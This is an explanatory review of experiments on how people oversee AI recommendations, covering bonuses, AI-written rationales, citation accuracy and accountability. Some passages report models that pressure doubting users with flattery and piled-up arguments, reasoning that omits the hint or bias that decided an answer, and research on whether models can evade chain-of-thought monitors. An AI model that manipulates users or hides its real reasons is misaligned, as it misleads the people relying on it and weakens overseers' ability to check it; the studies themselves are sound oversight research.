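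Some participants also found a way around the bonus. In the group with a bonus on every image, the rate at which participants chose to solve an image alone and then gave the AI's answer was 45%, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of this was probably honest agreement, since a person who looks carefully will often reach the same answer as a good AI. But some participants said they did it for the money. An employer who rewarded independent review could likewise end up with records of many independent reviews but no better decisions.

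The targeted bonus increased the mental effort that participants reported, and they completed fewer images. The bonus also works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

### Rejecting good advice

Both bonuses also made people reject more AI answers in cases where the AI was better than they were. People also underrely on AI without bonuses. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists did not perform better on average when shown AI predictions, but they did when given contextual information. They gave the AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two overlap. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect disease because of the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate signs would be.

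*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions and also made less effort when the AI was confident. These results are compatible because a reviewer decides both how hard to look and how much weight to give the AI after looking. Someone can accept a confident recommendation with little checking, then trust their own impression too much in a case they do examine.

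One of the researchers said in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that overconfidence accounted for most of the underuse. People acted as if their own information was much more accurate than it was, and this mattered more than doubts about the AI's accuracy. If that holds elsewhere, telling reviewers that a tool is good will do little to reduce underreliance, and showing them their own past mistakes might do more.

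### Whether better AI makes review less useful

An older experiment suggested that people can review an AI's recommendations less well when the AI is better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each. Recruiters given a lower-quality AI were more accurate than those given a higher-quality one. They also spent more time on the CVs and were less likely to select the AI's choice automatically. This was one task in one working paper, so it does not establish that better AI generally leads to worse decisions.

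*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help where people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt where the AI was more accurate. This suggests that adding a reviewer to a tool that is better than the reviewer often lowers accuracy.

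Newer work has not overturned this average but explains it more specifically. The 2026 experiments vary the direction of the error, the label on the work, the reviewer's pay and the AI's confidence. They show that reviewers do not uniformly overtrust or distrust AI. Shaw and Nave's results extend the concern from older prediction tools to chatbots.

Under the checking formula, a check is worth less as the tool makes fewer errors. If the error rate in the earlier illustration falls from 5% to 1%, a check is worth 6 minutes to the organisation instead of 30, so a ten-minute check of every case is no longer worthwhile. If the remaining errors are also harder to spot, and a check finds only 30% of them, its value falls to 3 minutes. But if the organisation uses the better tool for higher-stakes decisions, where an error loses it 5,000 minutes, a check that finds 60% of errors is worth 30 minutes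 again.

The value of a check also depends on where the errors are. If 80% of the remaining errors fall in one tenth of the cases, the error rate there is 8% and a check is worth 48 minutes to the organisation. In the other cases, it is worth little more than one minute. Better AI therefore makes checking every case less useful, but checking selected cases can remain very useful. The reviewer still has too little incentive to check even the risky tenth, because a check there is worth only 9.6 minutes to the reviewer, less than the ten needed to justify it.

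Selecting cases for review requires a way to tell in advance which ones are risky. Confidence scores can fail in the very cases that need review. A hiring tool that misreads a garbled recording may report high confidence in its low score, so no one would send that applicant's file to a reviewer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in combining information, it is usually best to give each case either to the AI or to a person, and rarely to a person with AI help. In the EU, leaving significant decisions entirely to the AI could bring them under Article 22 of the GDPR.

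## Experiments on reasons written by the AI

Reviewers often skip checks because checking doesn't seem worth the time. An AI's rationale could help them see where to look, or it could make the recommendation so easy to accept that checking seems unnecessary. Researchers have tested this by showing some reviewers a recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with reasons. Other experiments test whether the rationale is faithful, meaning that it gives the AI's real reasons. A good result on one question does not settle the other, because a rationale can be helpful without being faithful, and vice versa.

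### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for social ventures. Its staff screen out about half of the submissions before outside judges see the rest. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2024 test of AI help with this first screening, using real submissions to a health equity competition.

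Screeners apply five criteria. Staff regard three as objective: whether the proposal has reached the prototype stage, answers the competition's question and uses technology. They regard the other two as matters of opinion: whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve a judge's time. The researchers picked 48 of the 531 submissions at random and had GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, assess each one on all five criteria. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 and failing 28, and wrote a rationale of around 200 words for each criterion.

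Of the 228 screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, 113 were business undergraduates, and 43 came from a programme for low-income, first-generation students and recent graduates. The experiment compared decisions made with no AI recommendation, with the recommendation only, and with the recommendation and its rationale. Each screener worked under two of these three conditions, in random order, with a timer that counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal.

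| Share of decisions that matched GPT-4's | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Proposals GPT-4 would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Proposals GPT-4 would fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

Lane and colleagues found that GPT-4's recommendation had a large effect on screeners' agreement, while its rationale added only two points overall. The rationale mattered only when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion. In those cases, screeners who saw the rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often. On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

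*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) measured the quality of the screeners' 3,002 decisions by comparing them with in-depth expert evaluations. Screeners did better with AI than without it, whether or not they saw rationales. But the rationales increased compliance without increasing quality, and there were signs that they led people to reject more proposals that were unconventional but had high potential. According to the abstract, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with it. This presumably means percentage points, since agreement rose from 54% to 73% even without rationales.

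The newest version is less favourable to rationales. It finds that recommendations alone improve decision quality but recommendations with rationales do not (Wright 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). The researchers conclude that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a person checks the case independently and correctly overrides the AI. They say rationales do this by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, reports that four experts' judgments served as the benchmark. Screeners with rationales advanced fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the experts would have advanced.

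The 2025 and 2026 versions therefore differ on whether screeners who saw recommendations with rationales did better than screeners who saw no AI recommendations. This matters to an organisation whose tool always displays reasons, because one version implies that the tool helps and the other that it doesn't. Both versions report that adding reasons to a recommendation did not improve decisions, and that finding is safer to rely on.

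The experiment also has limitations. Two and a half minutes is very little time to check a 200-word rationale against a full application, let alone five of them. Reviewers with an hour might use the same text differently. Screeners in the "no AI" condition could still open an AI-generated summary of each proposal. The benchmark was expert opinion, so the results don't show whether screeners chose ventures that would have succeeded. The experiment also used GPT-4, which is several generations old. Newer models may give better recommendations, but they may also write more persuasive reasons for bad ones.

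Recommendations may have helped partly by making screeners stricter. The figures in the table imply that unaided screeners passed about 69% of the proposals, far more than the half that MIT Solve usually passes. GPT-4 passed 42%, partly because the researchers set its pass mark to screen out more than half. Its advice would have moved lenient screeners towards the usual standard even if it were only moderately good at telling strong proposals from weak ones. A note asking screeners to be stricter might have produced some of the same gain.

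### More agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions, with pay that depended on the result. Adding an explanation to the AI's advice raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Both changes are consistent with explanations simply making the students follow the AI more.

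Whether such explanations help on balance depends on how often the tool is right:

average gain = 4.3 × share of right advice − 4.6 × share of wrong advice

The gain is positive once the tool is right about 52% of the time, and it reaches 3.4 points when the tool is right 90% of the time. So an organisation with an accurate tool could reasonably want explanations even if they don't improve its reviewers' judgment. This assumes that the two effects stay the same size as the tool improves, which the experiment does not establish. Using explanations this way also gives up on the purpose of review. If the aim is only to make people follow the AI more often, it would be simpler to instruct them to follow it.

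Other experiments found little effect on accuracy. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which a language model analysed how each feature of a case might have contributed to an AI recommendation. Showing people this analysis, either all at once or one feature at a time, did not significantly improve their decisions. Digital Health Insights describes a study of physicians in which a language model's explanations also did not raise diagnostic accuracy significantly more than the AI's prediction alone. However, the physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. That could be valuable in an organisation where reviewers can pass cases they doubt to a colleague, because they would be more likely to pass on the cases they would have got wrong.

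Lay readers seem to be worse at this. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people language models' answers to test questions, along with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not make the answers more accurate or help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

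The researchers then changed the wording so that an explanation expressed doubt when the model's internal probabilities indicated doubt. This brought people's estimates closer to the truth. The experiment measured beliefs about answers and did not ask anyone to approve a decision, but it suggests an easy fix. A tool that writes three paragraphs for every applicant could write one that starts by stating how uncertain the score is.

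### Asking the AI to defend its answer

A careful reviewer who doubts a rationale may well ask the tool to justify it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues, examines how the tool responds. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports that 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

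When consultants questioned an answer, the replies usually added statistics and other support for the original conclusion. If they pressed further, the replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly "we" language. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

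The study shows a pattern in GPT-4's replies much more clearly than it shows an effect on people. Walsh's account gives no figure for how many consultants gave in, and no comparison group checked the answer another way. Defending an answer is also appropriate when it is right. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives a different number of participants, 244 consultants, so the 72 may be the subset who tried to validate GPT-4's output.

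Even so, Randazzo and colleagues give sensible practical advice, which is to check facts outside the chat and have a separate AI system criticise the output. A follow-up question in the same chat produces more text from the same tool, which the reader then has to check as well. Using a second AI needs its own test, since another language model could miss the same error or produce an equally fluent argument for a wrong correction.

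### Reasons that a reader can check

Explanations have also reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments with 731 people, mostly using mazes. An AI suggested which exit was correct, and for some participants it also highlighted a route. In easy mazes the route made little difference, because people could find the exit themselves. In hard mazes it reduced overreliance, since following a highlighted line takes much less effort than solving a large maze. Explanations that were harder to understand helped less. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for a right answer.

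This fits the checking calculation and explains some of the failures. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* discusses an earlier reading comprehension experiment in which people could check an AI's summary by reading the passage or by studying the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos points out that both were equally hard, so people unsurprisingly accepted the AI's answer without doing either.

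Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps people make better decisions with an AI only insofar as it lets them verify that the recommendation is right. An explanation that looks equally good for right and wrong recommendations can't help a reviewer tell them apart, so it can only raise or lower trust in all of them. This seems to be what happened with Khanna and colleagues' medical students. A highlighted route through a maze is different because a reviewer can see when the route is wrong.

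Two invented rationales for rejecting a job applicant illustrate the difference:

- "The post requires two years of payroll experience. The CV lists one payroll job, from March 2024 to May 2025."
- "The applicant shows limited strategic awareness and a communication style that may not suit a fast-paced team."

A panel member can check the payroll rationale in two minutes by opening the CV. If page two lists an earlier payroll job that the tool missed, the recommendation is wrong and the panel has a good reason to override it. The remark about strategic awareness sounds more like the judgment of an experienced recruiter, but a panel member would have to watch the whole recording to check it, and two people who did so could still disagree. The remark would also read the same if the tool had scored a garbled transcript.

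The MIT Solve experiment offers some support for this distinction. Rationales increased compliance most on subjective criteria, where there was least to check. Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they had a rationale. For example, a claim that a venture has no prototype can lead a screener to check the part of the application that describes one. However, the researchers did not assign people to click more, so it is also possible that screeners who already disagreed were looking for evidence to support their view.

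A rationale can be useful even when it doesn't help the reviewer verify a recommendation. In the physicians' case it improved confidence but not accuracy, but a rationale may also contain information that the reviewer lacks. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that people undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and improved their decisions. Chan attributes this to a failure to think through in advance how different explanations would change what they did. Rationales are therefore not necessarily useless where a quick check is impossible, but they call for caution in decisions that depend on taste or prediction, where almost any well-written reason will seem acceptable.

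### How researchers test for the real reason

Even the payroll rationale might not be the real reason. Suppose bad audio lowered the applicant's score, and the tool then wrote a rationale based on the CV. The panel could confirm the gap in experience and rightly reject the applicant. But nobody would learn about the audio problem, and the tool might later give a low score to an applicant who has all the required experience but a poor microphone.

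Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, when a system generates its explanation separately from its decision, the explanation may be chosen for plausibility instead of accuracy. The computer scientist Ernest Davis compares this to people, who also make up reasons for their judgments afterwards. Lane and colleagues describe the GPT-4 rationales in their own experiment as plausible narratives that give no real insight into how the model reached its output. Some rejections also depended partly on the researchers' choice of threshold, because a proposal failed if GPT-4 gave it less than a 75% chance of meeting a criterion. A screener reading a rationale about a weak prototype would not learn that the proposal would have passed on the same assessment with a lower threshold.

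Researchers can't read off a language model's real reasons directly, so they plant one. They ask a question and record the answer. They then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. In those cases the hint very probably made the difference, so a faithful rationale ought to mention it:

faithfulness rate = rationales that mention the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

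Suppose a tool rejects 100 applicants. Someone adds a note to each file that the head of department likes the applicant, and the tool then invites 40 of them. If the tool mentions the head of department in 10 of its 40 new rationales, the faithfulness rate is 25%. In the other 30, it probably praises the applicant's experience. Some answers also change by chance when a model runs twice, so careful versions of the test correct for this.

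*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of test well known. It tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning problem. In one version, the prompt included several worked examples whose right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Their step-by-step explanations for the wrong answers almost never mentioned the cue. In a test involving social stereotypes, the explanations justified stereotyped answers on other grounds.

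Later "reasoning" models write out much longer working before they answer, known as a chain of thought, which might give a more honest account of how they reached the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including an answer suggested by the user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the working mentioned it on average 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both rates were higher than those for older models that do not reason in this way. For a hint stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to the right answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

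The unfaithful working was also longer on average. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it averaged about 2,060 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), compared with about 1,440 for faithful working. Length was therefore a poor sign of faithfulness in this test, but Steyvers and colleagues found that readers treat it as a sign of reliability.

These percentages cover only cases in which a planted hint changed the answer. Most real recommendations contain no such hint, and a rationale that omits one can still be accurate in what it does say, so the percentages are not the share of all rationales that are false. Both models are more than a year old, and the rate varied a great deal with the kind of hint, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a particular tool in use today leaves out something important. They do show that a detailed, orderly rationale can omit the factor that decided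 the case.

### When the working is more trustworthy

A good objection to the hint test is that a model can take a suggested answer without writing anything down, so it has no need to mention it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that when a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the text has to contain the steps that led to the answer. In their experiments, models could hide what they were doing in such cases only with a lot of help, such as detailed instructions from people.

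This suggests that readers can place some trust in the steps a model writes out for a long calculation, such as whether a supplier's bid meets a budget over five years. They have less reason to trust the rationale for a "communication skills" score, because a model can produce that score in one step and may then write the rationale to fit it.

Many reviewers see only a short rationale written for them, not the AI's working, and the rationale is much easier to shape. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could follow instructions about their wording, for example to solve a genetics problem without using a particular word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 2.7% of the time in its working and 61.9% of the time in its final output. A vendor that instructs its tool to keep rationales positive, or never to mention age, can therefore expect the text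 the panel reads to comply fairly often. Such instructions would change the stated reasons without necessarily changing what influenced the score.

### What an unfaithful rationale can hide

This probably matters most for discrimination, because reviewers react when an explanation points to it. In a study described in Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI recommendation when its explanation highlighted gender instead of features relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate. Chan found a similar reaction in a lending experiment, where participants were more likely to override the most profitable recommendation when the explanation revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers.

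When their own bonus depended on repayment, Chan's participants asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. This looks like wilful ignorance, and it faded when the explanations were presented as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. Managers who are rewarded for results alone may therefore skip an AI's reasons when viewing them is optional.

A reviewer who reads the reasons can react only to a bias that appears in them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models decide which job applicants to interview, and varied the names and other signs of race and gender on otherwise identical CVs. Once the instructions included realistic details, such as a company description and a demand to be highly selective, several models favoured Black over white applicants and women over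 men. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

A panel that checked such rationales for any mention of race or gender would find none and might be reassured. The researchers found the bias by changing one detail and running the model again, and an organisation can use the same method on a single doubtful file. If a manager suspects that bad audio caused a low score, someone can correct the transcript and have the tool score it again. A jump from 40 to 70 with the same answers would be strong evidence that the bad audio lowered the score, even if neither rationale mentions it. Lane and colleagues warn that GPT-4 could assess the same proposal differently each time, so the manager would also need to have the unchanged transcript scored several times to see how much the score varies.

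## Experiments on citations and sources

A rationale can omit what actually produced a recommendation, and reading it more carefully won't reveal the omission. A source gives the reviewer something to check outside the tool, but this helps only if the citation is good and the reviewer opens it. Researchers have measured how often tools cite badly and, less thoroughly, how often readers open the sources.

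### Three ways a citation can fail

Suppose a hiring tool claims that an applicant has never run a payroll. It might cite a reference letter that does not exist, or a real letter that never mentions payroll. Or it might cite a transcript of the video interview that mistakenly records "I have now run payroll" as "I have never run payroll". A panel member who opened the transcript would find the sentence exactly as cited and would probably be reassured.

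| Failure | What the reviewer must do | Rough time per citation |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Open the link or look for the document | Seconds, or a few minutes if the page may have moved |
| The source exists but does not support the claim | Find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim | A minute for a short web page, ten or more for a long report |
| The source supports the claim but is unreliable | Find out who produced it and how, and look for independent evidence | Ten minutes to several hours |

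Most of these times are estimates, but the one-minute figure has some support from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Participants in that study spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a factual question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they did not.

Software can do much of the checking for dead links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three language models a program that tests whether a web address works, so that the models could correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from between 4.9% and 16.0%, depending on the model, to less than 1%. The program could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. A panel therefore shouldn't need to click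 40 links just to see whether they open, but a working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim.

### How often AI tools cite badly

Rao and colleagues also measured how often tools invent web addresses. Across ten models and research agents (tools that search the web repeatedly and write a report), 3–13% of the cited addresses had no working page and no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Most of these addresses probably never existed, but some could be real pages that went offline without being archived. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not apply to current tools.

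Newer models seem to do better on this, but they still often cite pages that do not support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Software checked whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific claim. The results for six of the models were:

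| Model | Links that worked | Sources on the right topic | Claims the source supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the headline would therefore nearly always be satisfied, often mistakenly. Later versions were not reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Models released since then could have higher or lower rates.

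The last column probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The judge failed a claim if the source contradicted it or did not mention it, or if the judge was uncertain, so a failed claim may still be true. The method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that it may not have been intended to support. The researchers reviewed only 50–100 of the judge's decisions by hand when they calibrated it.

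When Onweller and colleagues let two of the models do more searching, raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of links still worked at every limit. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. If so, a long report that took a lot of searching needs more checking than a short answer, even though it looks better researched.

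Unreliable sources are harder to count, because researchers would have to establish the facts independently. One hint comes from Rao and colleagues, who found that 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations went to the discussion site Reddit, compared with less than 1% for the other models. A Reddit post can be right, and may even be the best evidence of what customers complain about, but its author is often anonymous, so a reviewer has to confirm it elsewhere before relying on it.

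### Whether links make people more trusting

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 adults in the United States in spring 2024. Participants read Google's AI-generated answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One group of 814 saw the answers without links, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable links. Links raised average trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, and willingness to share the answer by 0.121 points. The effect on trust is statistically significant but small, at about 1.5% of the scale's range.

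The researchers also replaced one link in some of the answers with one that was broken (for five queries) or led to an irrelevant page (for two). Trust fell by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated.

That conclusion is a little too strong. An altered answer had only one bad link, so people may have been responding to the good ones. The margin of error also allows for a fall of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what links had added. The estimate for irrelevant links is much less precise, and those links are more worrying because they open normally. The experiment does show that participants did not react strongly to a bad link. Even those who had a bad link in their first answer, when people spent the most time on the page, did not trust that answer significantly less.

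In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five. For some, the citations were web pages that a Google search had returned for the answer. For others, they came at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about mortgages.

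Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. This gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, although the abstract presents it as trust increasing even when citations are random. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

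Each citation in this experiment appeared only as a number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. They did so for just 9.8% of the answers that had citations. Most ratings therefore came from people who had not looked at that answer's citations, so it is unclear why random citations lowered trust as much as they did, though some of the difference may be chance.

Ding and colleagues count hovering over a citation as checking it, although hovering reveals only the page's address, not its contents. People who hovered trusted the answer less, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, because someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look. Average trust was 7.55 when people hovered over random citations, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing a random citation also didn't reduce their trust in the chatbot's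 later answers. If reviewers behave the same way, one who finds a bad citation may correct it and then accept the next recommendation as readily as before.

### Sources and decisions

Higher trust is a problem only when it leads people to accept wrong answers. Kim and colleagues tested whether it does. They had 308 people each answer eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), with three clickable sources, or with both.

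| Share who gave the same answer as the AI | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Adding an explanation made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, much as the rationales did in the experiments on medical students. Sources without an explanation were more useful, raising agreement by 6 points when the AI was right and lowering it by 10 points when it was wrong. When people saw both an explanation and sources, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone.

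Whether to show explanations alongside sources depends on how accurate the tool is. Compared with showing sources alone, showing both raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy would therefore be the same with either display if the AI were right about 57% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the effects stay the same size, people would answer about 74% of questions correctly with both and 69% with sources alone. They would get 90% right by always following the AI, which is a familiar problem with judging a display by final accuracy.

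Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil, for example, gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, so Brazil had roughly half. People followed the AI in 69.7% of cases where a wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% where it was consistent. Only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers did not insert these at random, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Checking for contradictions takes little time, but it won't catch an error in a consistent explanation.

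The favourable result for sources comes from fairly good conditions, since every source was real and relevant and most seemed accurate. Citations as poor as those Onweller and colleagues measured might make wrong answers more convincing. But the experiment's researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answers tended to sound right. Reviewers who know their field might use the same sources better.

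### How often readers open a source

Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened at least one source in about 26% of the cases when sources were available. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened one and 45 always did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open sources. Even people who opened a source still answered incorrectly most of the time when the AI was wrong.

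In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to a researcher on a video call. They checked sources in 64% of the cases where sources were available. Being watched may have made them more diligent, although the two studies also differed in other ways. Li and Aral's click data can't be used to calculate a comparable rate, because the data include all clicks on a page, including those on the rating questions.

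These participants were paid volunteers answering questions in 2024, and none had to defend a decision to colleagues. A reviewer at work has more reason to check sources, but may have far more than three sources to open.

### Checking some of 40 citations

Suppose an AI tool writes a report that recommends a supplier. It has 40 citations, and 4 are false, in the sense that the source does not support the claim. A reviewer opens 5 at random and recognises any false one. The chance of missing all four is

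36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 ≈ 57%

so the chance of finding at least one is about 43%. Opening 10 raises it to 70%, and reaching 90% takes 17. The result also depends heavily on how many citations are false:

| Citations opened | 1 of 40 false | 4 of 40 false | 16 of 40 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 43% | 94% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% | over 99% |
| 17 | 42.5% | 90% | over 99% |

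The last column is close to the result for GPT-5.2, where the judge found no support for about 41% of claims. At that rate, checking five citations almost always reveals that the report can't be trusted. Spot checks are much less likely to find a single false citation, even though the decision may depend on it. A reviewer with time to check ten citations would do well to start with the few that the recommendation depends on, then pick the rest at random.

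A reviewer who opens 10 of the 40 citations will find, on average, only one of the four false ones, so correcting it and approving the report will usually leave others in place. Checking the remaining 30 or sending the report back would be safer. At five minutes per citation, checking 10 takes 50 minutes and checking all 40 takes more than three hours.

Researchers sample for the same reason. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a test of three open-source research systems, each made up of several agents. For each of 20 research tasks, the researchers sampled up to ten sentences per agent, because evaluating every sentence would be impractical. Sampling works well for estimating each agent's average error rate, which was their aim, but a reviewer has to approve one particular report and needs to know whether its important claims are true.

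An organisation that requires sources but no checking is still in the top row of the table. Current tools can easily meet the requirement, because they nearly always produce working links to relevant pages. The report will look more trustworthy but still contain its false citations. The rule might do some good if the person preparing the report checks the links because they expect a colleague to open them, but they will soon stop expecting this if nobody ever does. Requiring a named person to open ten links at random would raise the chance of finding a false citation from zero to 70% in the example with four false citations.

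### Readers who come later

Sources that the first reader ignores can still help someone else. A panel member approving a shortlist has little time and little reason to doubt one citation out of 40. A rejected applicant who ran a payroll for three years doesn't need to sample the citations, because she knows that the claim that she never did is false and will go straight to it. If the tool had given only a rationale about her "limited experience", she could dispute it but would have no document to point to.

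Each additional reader also makes a false citation more likely to be caught. If each reader has a 5% chance of opening a particular false citation and recognising the problem, 20 independent readers have a 64% chance of catching it between them. Detection is therefore more likely in a widely circulated report than in a hiring file that three people see. This calculation assumes that readers do not skip the check because they think someone else has done it.

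The source also has to remain available. Rao and colleagues found that about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent pointed to pages that had once existed. An auditor who follows such a link a year later may be unable to tell whether the page ever supported the claim. An organisation can avoid this by saving a dated copy of each source when it makes the decision. For the payroll claim, it would need to keep the interview recording as well as the transcript, since only the recording would reveal the transcription error.

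## Experiments on requiring people to give reasons

Since many reviewers never open the sources, an organisation can try to get them to check by requiring a written justification. People who expect to explain a decision may examine it more carefully, but they might also decide first and then look for a presentable reason.

### When having to explain helps

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and found that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion and don't know which answer their audience prefers. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about accuracy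 and how people reached a judgment than about a particular result.

An earlier experiment explains why the timing and the audience matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a model of how people respond when they have to justify their views. People who have not yet committed themselves to a position tend to move towards the audience's view if they know it, because agreement takes little effort to defend. If they don't know it, they have to anticipate objections from several sides, so their thinking becomes more complex. People who have already committed themselves to a position mostly look for arguments that support it, which the paper calls bolstering.

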